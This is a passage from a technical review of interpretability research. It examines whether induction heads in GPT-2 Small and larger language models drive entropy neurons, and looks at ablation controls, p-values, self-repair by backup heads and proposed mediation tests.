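Huang found this error in existing code and compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001. An importance ranking from the faulty code is therefore close to useless. Huang doesn't estimate how common the error is in published work. BOS ablation avoids the error because it changes the attention weights, which the model uses before the output projection.

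### Lost confidence behind an accuracy of 99.5%

In Huang's copying task, the prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. GPT-2 Small ranked the right word first in 99.5% of 200 examples, but the average log-probability of that word was only −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%.

Huang measures every effect in log-probability because accuracy doesn't always fall when an ablation makes the right answer less likely. If an ablation lowers the right word's log-probability by 0.41 nats, a probability of 44% falls to 29%, but the word can still be the top prediction, which leaves accuracy unchanged. GPT-2 Small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them, but the log-probability of the right answer could still fall from its average of −7.44.

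### What random control heads rule out

Ablating five induction heads could change a model's confidence simply because removing any five heads would. To test this, researchers can ablate five randomly chosen heads as a control. If that has much less effect, they can rule out this explanation.

Several other explanations remain. As in the document experiments, most heads in a random set may be inactive, so removing any five active heads might have had the same effect as removing the induction heads. The tested heads could also be in a layer where most heads matter, or be necessary for nearly everything the model does.

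Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give an example of the last possibility. They looked for the heads and MLPs that five models use for six tasks, including addition and science questions. For most tasks, ablating the selected components lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating a task's own components did only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more damage on average than ablating those selected for a different task, depending on the selection method. The comparison with random components would not have shown how small this difference was. The components shared between tasks were mostly whole MLPs, so sets of heads alone might be more specific to a task.

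A better comparison uses control heads that resemble the tested heads in everything except copying:

| Property to match | What could explain the result otherwise |
|---|---|
| Number of heads | Removing more heads usually does more damage |
| Layer | Early heads affect more of the later components |
| Output size | Removing a longer vector changes the residual stream more |
| Idleness | Ablating a head that is already idle changes almost nothing |
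| Effect on unrelated text | The tested heads may be needed for most predictions |

Whether a head is idle matters especially with BOS ablation, because ablating an idle head this way does nothing. In the two-number example, BOS ablation moves the copying head from (4, 3) to (1, 0), a distance of about 4.2, but leaves an idle head at (1, 0). Many of the control heads in the GPT-2 Small experiment may have been idle.

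Output size matters in any study of confidence because removing a long vector changes the final LayerNorm's divisor, even if the head has nothing to do with copying. One could match output size and idleness together by measuring how far the ablation moves a head's output on the test text:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_i\, \| r_i - r_i' \|$$

Here $r_i$ is the head's normal output at position $i$ and $r_i'$ is its output under ablation. Control heads with the same $d$ as the induction heads would lose an equally large part of their output.

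How control heads are matched for size can change the conclusion. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studied a language model, Gemma 4 31B, on non-language tasks with its weights frozen. Ablating one of its heads did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating control heads with a similar activation size, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output-projection weights of similar size, so the head was much less unusual than it had first seemed.

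An effect can also remain after the comparison heads are matched more closely. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and blocked sets of 100 heads from attending to the image. Blocking some of these sets had a far larger effect than blocking random sets from the same layers, even when the random heads were also matched on how much attention they paid to the image.

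### How many controls a comparison needs

If the tested heads were no different from the control heads, their effect would be equally likely to have any rank among all the effects measured. With $B$ control ablations, the chance that the tested heads come first is then $1/(B+1)$. More generally, if $k$ of the controls have an effect at least as large as the tested heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

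The smallest possible value, which requires $k = 0$, depends only on the number of controls:

| Control ablations | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 6 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 250 | 1/251 = 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 = 0.001 |

The GPT-2 Small experiment had six control ablations of single heads, three of pairs and three of groups of three. By this calculation, the p-value cannot be below 1/7 for a single induction head or below 1/4 for a pair or a group of three, however large the effect is. The effect could still be real, since the p-value depends only on ranks, not on the size of the gap, and the gap between L5H1 and the controls was large. But six heads are too few to show how often another head in those layers would have as large an effect. Even if all 21 other heads in layers 5 and 6 had served as single-head controls, the lowest possible p-value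 would have been 1/22, or 0.045.

Comparing with a single random set is even worse. In another experiment, Kadir and Sonntag forced 100 heads to attend either to the part of an image with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one, and measured the difference in the right answer's probability. For random sets from the same layers as the tested heads, this difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so whether the tested heads seemed to matter could have depended on which random set a researcher drew.

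More comparisons also require more controls. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, and their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 controls, the corrected p-value could not have fallen below 0.57. They used 250 controls for the two most promising sets, which gave a corrected value of 0.048.

### Five heads that beat every control

Huang ablated each head of GPT-2 Small by itself on half of the copying examples and selected the five with the largest effects. On the other half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats for control sets of five random heads and 0.051 nats for control sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads, so $p$ is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

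This result shows that the five heads' effects were not due to chance in the first half of the examples. It shows little else, because Huang had selected the heads for their large effects. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974, so the top five from one half were nearly certain to have larger effects than random heads in the other. The same p-value would be more informative for heads selected by their attention pattern, which doesn't guarantee any effect.

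To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems. The five heads still had an advantage of 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random sets. But about 77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.078. In a larger, preplanned run with 500 examples per task, the advantage shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. These results don't establish that the effect is specific to copying in GPT-2 Small. In DistilGPT2, the advantage was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it.

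The first run implies that ablating one of the selected heads also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats, around two-thirds of the drop on copying. This comparison is somewhat rough because the model was already very unsure of the answers to the addition problems before the ablation.

### Important heads that are not induction heads

The five heads Huang selected are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. They don't include L5H1, L5H5 or L6H9, the three heads with the highest induction scores in the GPT-2 Small experiment. Huang doesn't claim that the selected heads perform induction, but it may seem strange that a test of copying missed the best-known copying heads.

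One likely reason is that Huang ablated the heads one at a time. If several induction heads raise the same token's logit, the others can keep its probability high when one is removed. An early head can be harder to replace, because heads in layer 0 read the tokens before any other component has processed them, and everything later in the model can depend on their output. Ablating one could therefore damage both copying and addition, as Huang found. Being early can't explain the result for L11H0, which is in the last layer.

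Zero ablation may also have inflated the effects of heads with a large constant output. Huang mentions that zero ablation puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, but did not repeat the test with mean ablation. Another possible reason is that Huang's examples repeat only three words before the word to be copied, while L5H1 seems to respond mainly to longer matches.

A head can have a high induction score without a large ablation effect, or the reverse, and even two scores based on attention can disagree. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by how much they attended to the relevant part of an image. When they changed only which tokens' attention they measured, about half of the top 100 heads changed, compared with 1 to 4 heads when they used a different half of the same data. Ablating the heads they found using the question's tokens mattered, but ablating those they found using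 the prompt's last token mattered no more than ablating random heads.

An induction score is a reasonable way to choose heads for the question of confidence, because the hypothesis is about heads that copy. But heads outside the chosen set could activate the entropy neurons just as strongly. To find any that do, one would have to ablate every head in turn and record the neurons' activations. In GPT-2 Small, this would take only 144 runs over the test text.

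### Removing many heads at once

Bajaj and colleagues ablated up to 300 high-scoring heads together. They drew their control heads at random from outside the top 300, which kept strong induction heads out of the control group. They don't mention matching the controls by layer or activity.

The instruction-tuned Mistral gave the next word in the shuffled list a probability of 1.4% with 100 induction heads ablated and 6.9% with 100 random heads ablated. This difference of 5.5 percentage points overstates what the induction heads contribute. The probability was about 4.3% with only one head ablated, so removing the induction heads lowered it by about 3 points, and removing the random heads raised it by almost as much. When controls have an effect of their own, one also has to compare each ablation with the intact model.

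In the base versions of Mistral and Qwen, the printed probabilities after removing 150 random heads are identical to those after removing 250, and those for 200 are identical to those for 300. Removing another hundred heads is unlikely to leave the probabilities exactly the same, so the figures for the largest ablations may be unreliable.

In a second test, Bajaj and colleagues gave the models ten lists of 14 letters and had them reproduce the last one. The table shows how likely the tuned models were to follow a letter with its successor in the list:

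| Heads ablated | Llama, induction | Llama, random | Qwen, induction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 induction heads has a clearly different effect from removing 50 random heads. At 100 heads, removing random heads is about as damaging as removing induction heads in Llama, and more damaging in Qwen. The comparison is therefore useful only if the model still works without the random heads.

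### A group of heads found from the weights

The group that Wang found from GPT-2 Small's weights has 30 heads. Its five induction heads are L7H2 and L7H10 in addition to L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9. In the intact model, the loss fell by 12.40 nats from the first copy of a random sequence to the second, and the table shows how much of this drop each ablation removed. For each set of heads, Wang ablated five control sets with the same number of heads in each layer:

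| Heads ablated | Copying removed | Controls, median | Controls, highest | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

With five controls, no p-value here can be below 1/6. This hardly matters for the whole group, because its 94.7% is far above the highest control, 4.9%. The controls are better than purely random heads because they rule out the possibility that any 30 heads in the same layers would have the same effect. However, they are not matched to the group on activity or on how much their removal harms predictions on ordinary text. When Wang ablated the whole group, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats,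 so the group does more than copy random tokens, although ordinary text also contains repeats that the model can no longer use.

The row for the other 24 heads shows why one control set would not be enough. Ablating these heads removed 13.5% of the copying, more than twice the median for the five control sets, but ablating one of those sets removed 36.1%.

The combined effect is also much larger than the sum of the separate effects. Ablating L4H11 removes 1.9% and ablating the other 24 heads removes 13.5%, but ablating them all together removes 72.9%. Wang interprets this as redundancy, where some heads can do the work of others. For example, if L4H11 and some of the 24 heads provide the same information, copying would fail only when both are missing. Ablating a head alone can therefore greatly understate its role in the mechanism, which makes it less surprising that Huang's top five contained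 no induction heads. Similarly, ablating only three of the five induction heads in GPT-2 Small may have understated their combined effect on the entropy neurons.

Redundancy seems to be greater in some larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top five induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying, while ablating a group of 47 heads that includes those five removed 93.4%. A researcher who ablated only five heads in that model could easily conclude, wrongly, that induction heads hardly matter.

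Layer-matched controls become impossible when the tested group is very large. In Pythia-2.8B, the group has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in 17 of the layers. Those layers have too few other heads to fill a control set, so 222 of the control heads came from the group itself. Ablating the control set removed 90.5% of the copying, nearly as much as the 97.1% removed by ablating the group. Ablating the same number of heads from outside the group removed 2.9%, but those heads were not matched by layer.

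In GPT-Neo-125M, the controls failed for a different reason. Ablating 32 random heads from outside the group removed 63.5% of the copying. Ablating a layer-matched set removed 97.1%, even though only two heads in that set came from the group. Copying in this model breaks down after almost any large ablation. Wang therefore reports GPT-Neo as a caveat and does not count it as evidence that the group is special.

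## How far the evidence supports a causal link

The claim that induction heads "drive" entropy neurons could mean only that the two tend to be active together, or that the heads change the model's confidence through the neurons by a known amount. Huang sets out a similar range of claims about attention heads, from the weakest, that a head's activity correlates with a behaviour, to the strongest, that the head has a known role in the mechanism behind it. For the five heads selected on the copying task in GPT-2 Small, Huang claims only that ablating them affects copying more than ablating control heads does.

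For heads and neurons, the claims run as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Test it requires | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons are active together | Record both on the same text | Found in GPT-2 Small and larger models |
| Removing the heads changes the neurons | Ablate the heads and record the neurons | Found in GPT-2 Small and three larger models |
| Other heads don't have the same effect | Ablate matched control heads | Partly supported |
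| The heads can excite the neurons by themselves | Add the heads' signal to text that doesn't repeat | Little effect in GPT-2 Small |
| The neurons carry a known part of the heads' effect on entropy | Ablate the heads but hold the neurons at their original values | Missing from both studies |

The ablations in the repeated-text experiment by Stolfo and colleagues and the document experiment by Kuleshova and colleagues are good evidence that removing induction heads makes entropy neurons less active. The evidence that other heads lack this effect is weaker, because one study used only six control heads and the other drew its controls at random.

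The heads may still matter even though they didn't excite the neurons on new text, since a cause can require other conditions. But if the neurons also need a second signal, it would be more accurate to say that the heads help activate them. Kuleshova and colleagues similarly write that head activity "contributes to" the excitation of the neurons.

All these results come from ablations in fully trained models. An independent check could build on the retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues, who changed the training data to make induction heads form earlier or later. One could record when entropy neurons start responding to repeated text in each version. If the response always appeared soon after the heads formed, that would support a causal link without any ablation. The comparison would work only while the heads were forming, because the altered models eventually reached similar induction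 scores. The changed data might also affect the neurons directly, rather than through the heads.

### Two links measured separately

Kuleshova and colleagues propose that induction heads affect entropy by acting on entropy neurons, which change the LayerNorm's divisor. They tested this path in two parts, finding that ablating the heads reduced the neurons' activity and that ablating the neurons lowered entropy. Combining the two results assumes that the part of the neurons' activity that depends on the heads is also the part that affects entropy.

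That assumption can fail. Suppose a group has two neurons, each with an activation of 5, and only the first affects entropy. Ablating the heads leaves the first at 5 and lowers the second to 1. By Kuleshova and colleagues' measure, the group's combined activity falls from 7.1 to 5.1. Ablating both neurons lowers entropy. Both tests succeed, even though the heads have no effect on entropy through these neurons.

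The case is stronger in GPT-2 Small, where Stolfo and colleagues followed single neurons. They capped neuron 11.2378 at its average activation on the first copy of a repeated sequence, which lowered entropy by up to 70%. The neuron fell to about the same level when they ablated all three induction heads. The capped run therefore approximates what the model would do if the heads kept copying but no longer excited this neuron.

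This evidence covers only one neuron. The opposite test, ablating the heads while keeping the neurons excited, would show how much certainty the heads add by copying.

### Heads off, neurons held

This combination is part of a mediation test, which separates the effect that passes through a particular component from the effect that doesn't. It would take three runs on the same text:

1. Run the intact model and store the activation of every entropy neuron at every position.
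2. Ablate the induction heads and let the neurons respond.
3. Ablate the heads again, but set each neuron to its stored activation.

The difference in entropy between the second and third runs is the part of the heads' effect that passes through the neurons. Neither study reports the third run.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose four tokens are possible. Without the induction heads, the copied token has a logit of 2 and the others have a logit of 0. The heads add 2 to the copied token's logit, and they also excite neurons that multiply all logits by 0.55:

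| Heads | Neurons | Copied token's logit | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Excited by the heads | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Ablated | Free to respond, so idle | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Ablated | Held at their excited level | 1.1 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Active | Held at their idle level | 4.0 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

If an experimenter only ablates the heads, entropy rises from 0.84 to 0.92, and the heads seem to matter little for confidence. With the neurons held at their excited level, it rises to 1.24. Write $H_{hn}$ for the entropy, where $h$ is 1 if the heads are active and $n$ is 1 if the neurons are excited. The total effect of the heads is then

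$$H_{11} - H_{00} = \underbrace{(H_{11} - H_{01})}_{\text{not through the neurons}} + \underbrace{(H_{01} - H_{00})}_{\text{through the neurons}}$$

In the example, the heads lower entropy by 0.40 nats through copying and raise it by 0.32 nats through the neurons. The small net decrease of 0.08 nats hides both effects.

The last row of the table gives another way to split the change in entropy. With the neurons idle, copying lowers entropy by about 0.7, and exciting the neurons then raises it by about 0.6. The total is the same, but both parts are larger, because shrinking the logits by the same amount adds more entropy when the copied token is further ahead. A study should therefore report both splits, and in nats, because the neurons' part would be −400% of the total, which is hard to interpret.

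The ablation should replace the induction heads' output with their output on text without repetition, because an average over repeated text would keep the entropy neurons active. As a control, one could hold fixed the same number of other last-layer neurons, chosen to have similar activations and output weights. If that changed entropy just as much, the effect would not be specific to the entropy neurons.

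Holding neurons at a level that doesn't match the rest of the model puts the model in an unnatural state. This is less of a problem in the last layer, because only the final LayerNorm and the output matrix come after it.

### Backup heads

Researchers have already run this kind of test on self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one. They first noticed it in GPT-2 Small, in sentences where the model has to choose between two names. McGrath and colleagues (2023) then studied it by ablating whole layers on a single dataset, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text.

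"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares what a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is ablated. If the head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Over a million tokens of text, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was ablated.

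Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much other heads can hide the effect of an ablation by compensating for it. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads in GPT-2 Small help predict "Mary". The logit of the right name exceeds that of the other name by 2.57 in the intact model and by 2.29 with the three heads ablated. Eight backup heads make up much of the loss by increasing their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

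To test whether the backup heads caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads and held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The gap between the names fell by a further 0.57. The missing test on confidence would use the same design, holding entropy neurons fixed instead of backup heads and measuring entropy instead of the gap between the names.

Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model because they may do very little there. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing the main heads increased the effect of ablating each one. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method using only the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads that changed the output about as much, the ranking no longer identified the backups. The backups therefore respond to the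 loss of the main heads in particular, not to damage in general.

Induction heads can have backups too. In eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues tried to use only a subset of each model's heads to reproduce the full model's response to losing its main induction heads. In every model, adding further induction heads chosen by their method worked better than adding the same number of random heads. The method's scores were much less informative about single heads, and their rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12 across 12 tests.

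Removing five induction heads from GPT-2 Small left about 40% of the copying, so ablating only the top heads may understate how much induction heads both raise and restrain the model's certainty.

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10. During self-repair, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's logit less. Backup heads, by contrast, attend to the name more and raise its logit.

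If the proposed path is real, entropy neurons restore confidence much as the suppressing heads do. Ablating the induction heads would make the neurons less active, which would let the logits grow and offset some of the lost certainty. In the invented example, the model would lose 0.40 nats of certainty if the neurons stayed as active as before, but their drop in activity restores 0.32 nats.

### Repair without a switch

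*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of what is called "repair" was present before the ablation, rather than switched on by the loss. In the intact model, a later component already opposes an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one removes what the later one was opposing.

Removing a signal completely can't distinguish these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues changed its strength in steps. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then scaled the signal in these neurons by a factor $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons behave normally, at 0 they carry no difference between true and false, and at −1 they signal the opposite answer. For a later component $r$, the proposed rule is

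$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is how much $r$ supports the right answer. Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. Normally, $r$ works against the right answer with a strength of 1. When the signal is gone, it supports the answer with a strength of 1. An experimenter who compared only these two points might think that $r$ had switched on to help, although it followed the same straight line throughout.

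Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The straight lines also predicted most of the variation at intermediate strengths, which Ahmad and colleagues had left out when fitting them. These results don't show how common such opposition is elsewhere in a model, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The rule holds only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

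Gong and colleagues also found a gradual response, in which the backup heads did more as more of the main heads disappeared, even though they call the backups "dormant". In the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

The same method would be useful for entropy neurons. One could move the output of L5H1, the most important induction head in the GPT-2 Small experiment, from its normal value to its idle value in steps and record the activation of neuron 11.2378 at each step. A steady decline would suggest that the neuron responds to the head at every level of output. A sudden drop would fit the circuit Stolfo and colleagues suggested, in which the neuron activates only when two signals arrive together.

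### Entropy without entropy neurons

Ablating a head also changes the length of the residual stream, so entropy can change even if every entropy neuron stays the same. Let $S$ be the final LayerNorm's divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. If no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

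where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head had added 0.5 to it, and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The larger scale applies to every other logit as well, which by itself makes the model more certain.

The size of this effect depends on the direction of the head's output. If the stream has a length of 100 and the head adds a vector of length 10 that points the same way as the rest, removing it leaves 90, and what remains is scaled up by 11%. If the head's vector is at right angles to the rest, removing it leaves 99.5, and the remainder is scaled up by only 0.5%. Rushing and Nanda suspect that when heads strongly predict the right token, they often point the same way as the rest of the stream, because other components are probably predicting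 that token too.

One experiment ablated a late head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on another text shrank the divisor in the final layer normalization, which scales the logits, on 91% of those tokens. The divisor shrank on 99% of them when the replacement was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. The choice of ablation can therefore affect how confident the model seems afterwards.

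Estimates of how much the LayerNorm contributes to self-repair vary widely. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for 30%. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm divisors at their original values in the name task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Ahmad and colleagues found that the LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. The studies measured different things. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the correct token on ordinary text, where a change in the divisor has its full effect, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how much single components contributed to a true-or-false answer. None of the three studies measured entropy.

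Ablating induction heads could lower entropy either by reducing the norm of the residual stream or by making entropy neurons less active, and measuring entropy alone would not distinguish the two. The fall in the neurons' activity is harder to explain by a smaller norm alone. Because a LayerNorm also comes before the MLP, a smaller norm would enlarge the input to the last layer's neurons, which should, if anything, make an active neuron more active.

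A fourth run would separate the two effects by ablating the heads, leaving the neurons free to respond and holding the final divisor at its original value. This would remove every effect that passes through the divisor, whatever its cause. If entropy were about the same as in the run with the neurons held, the neurons would account for nearly all of the divisor's influence. Otherwise, the heads themselves or other components would also be changing the divisor.

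### Repetition neurons

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) also ablated heads and neurons together, but the neurons were of a different kind, called repetition neurons. To find them, Doan and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before a model started repeating itself with its average in the 30 tokens after. They selected the neurons whose activation rose most across 1,000 generated texts.

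Doan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained ten labelled examples, and the model had to decide whether another sequence had a pattern, such as "XHXH", or none, such as "ZEWF". Across five tasks, ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced the share of patterned sequences the model recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads reduced it by 53 to 77 points. Ablating both reduced it by over 90% in three of the five tasks. Ablating random heads and random neurons together made almost no difference.

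Ablating one induction head had little effect, but the paper is inconsistent about how many must be ablated to disable pattern detection. It gives the number as three or more heads in one place and as 3% in the conclusion, which would be about 31 of the model's 1,024 heads. The losses reported for three heads match those in the table for 3%, so the larger number may be correct.

Some of the loss in accuracy on patterned sequences could also come from a greater tendency to call sequences patternless. When Doan and colleagues ablated the induction heads, the model got better at recognising sequences without a pattern, by 3 to 38 percentage points. A model that called everything patternless would score zero on patterned sequences and 100% on the rest. The results therefore show that the heads matter for answering "pattern", but they don't fully separate a loss of the ability to recognise patterns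 from a greater tendency to call sequences patternless.

Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect the repetition and then activate the repetition neurons. Ablating both did more damage than ablating either alone, but this doesn't establish that order. In a strict chain, completely ablating either part would break it, so ablating the other as well should do no further damage. The extra damage could mean that the heads and neurons work partly by separate routes, or that they form a chain that each ablation only weakens. For example, if ablating the heads lets 40% of the signal through and ablating the neurons lets 50% through, ablating both would let 20% through. Recording the neurons while the heads are ablated would help distinguish these cases. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their account rests only on changes in performance.

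They also did not test whether repetition neurons affect confidence. Repetition neurons could overlap with entropy neurons, which are among the last-layer neurons whose activation changes most when text repeats. But a neuron that responds strongly to repetition can simply promote the repeated token, which would make the model more certain.

As Doan and colleagues ablated more induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model began producing broken output, and they conclude that this model breaks easily. This matters for the document experiments because a broken model may well be less certain, whether or not the lost heads had raised certainty by copying. When Kuleshova and colleagues ablated the top five induction heads, entropy rose in every model they tested. This makes breakage a less likely explanation, but checking that the ablated models still write normal text would help rule it out. Qwen2.5-7B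 changed more smoothly in Doan and colleagues' tests and might be a better choice for such an experiment.

### Neurons that respond to certainty

Entropy neurons might become active whenever the model is very confident about the next token, whether that confidence comes from induction heads or other components. Ablating induction heads on repeated text would still make the neurons less active, because the model would become less confident.

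Some evidence fits this explanation. Neuron 11.2378 is also active on ordinary text, as in the passage where GPT-2 Small confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy". Responding to confidence of any kind would help a neuron protect against confident mistakes. Neuron 11.2870 fits less well, because its activity is highest at the start of a repeat and falls as the repeat continues, while the model's certainty stays high.

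The neurons stayed active when Stolfo and colleagues replaced the induction heads' outputs with their averages. This seems to be evidence that the neurons respond to a general signal from the heads rather than to the model's certainty about the next token. But they did not report the model's entropy in this test. If other heads kept copying and the model remained certain, the neurons could still have been responding to that certainty.

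The entropy neurons may also respond to repetition that other components detect. Duplicate-token heads, for example, could signal repetition without any induction head. In GPT-2 Small, most of the entropy neurons get their strongest direct inputs from components later than the induction heads, and induction heads might be only one of several influences on those components.

These explanations make different predictions about how active the neurons should be:

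| Test | Certainty | Repetition found by duplicate-token heads | Signal from induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar phrase, such as "once upon a", with no repetition | Active | Idle | Idle |
| A name that recurs with a different surname each time | Mostly idle | Active | Active |
| An exact repeat, with the induction heads ablated and the copied token's score restored | Active | Active | Idle |
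| An exact repeat, with only the duplicate-token heads ablated | Active | Idle | Active |

The first two tests need only ordinary runs of the model. In the third, the experimenter would change the residual stream before it reaches the last layer's neurons, adding a vector that promotes the copied token and scaling it until the entropy matches that of the intact model. A neuron may respond to certainty in general, but more strongly when text repeats. Comparing many passages with equal entropy, some with repetition and some without, would show how much repetition adds to the neuron's response.

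If the neurons respond to certainty in general, ablating the induction heads would still change the neurons' activity, and the neurons would still carry some of the heads' effect on entropy. The mediation test would measure that effect correctly, but it would be wrong to describe the neurons as part of a special circuit for induction.

### Model size and the choice of neurons

The most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Stolfo and colleagues also found that repeated text changed the activity of entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B, but they ablated induction heads only in GPT-2 Small. The evidence from ablating heads in larger models comes from Kuleshova and colleagues, who measured the neurons as a group.

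The two studies also selected neurons differently, since only Stolfo and colleagues required large output weights. A mediation test that held a poorly chosen group of neurons fixed could find a small effect because the group left out the important ones. Repeating the test with increasingly large groups would show whether the measured effect levels off.

Holding only entropy neurons fixed would also leave out other neurons that adjust confidence. Token frequency neurons become more active on repeated text in Pythia 410M, but Stolfo and colleagues report no test of whether induction heads activate them. Leaving them out probably matters less in GPT-2 Small, where entropy neurons have a much larger effect than token frequency neurons on how closely the predictions follow overall token frequencies. In Pythia, well under half of the entropy neurons' effect passes through the LayerNorm, so a test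 focused on the LayerNorm divisor could miss much of how that model adjusts its confidence.
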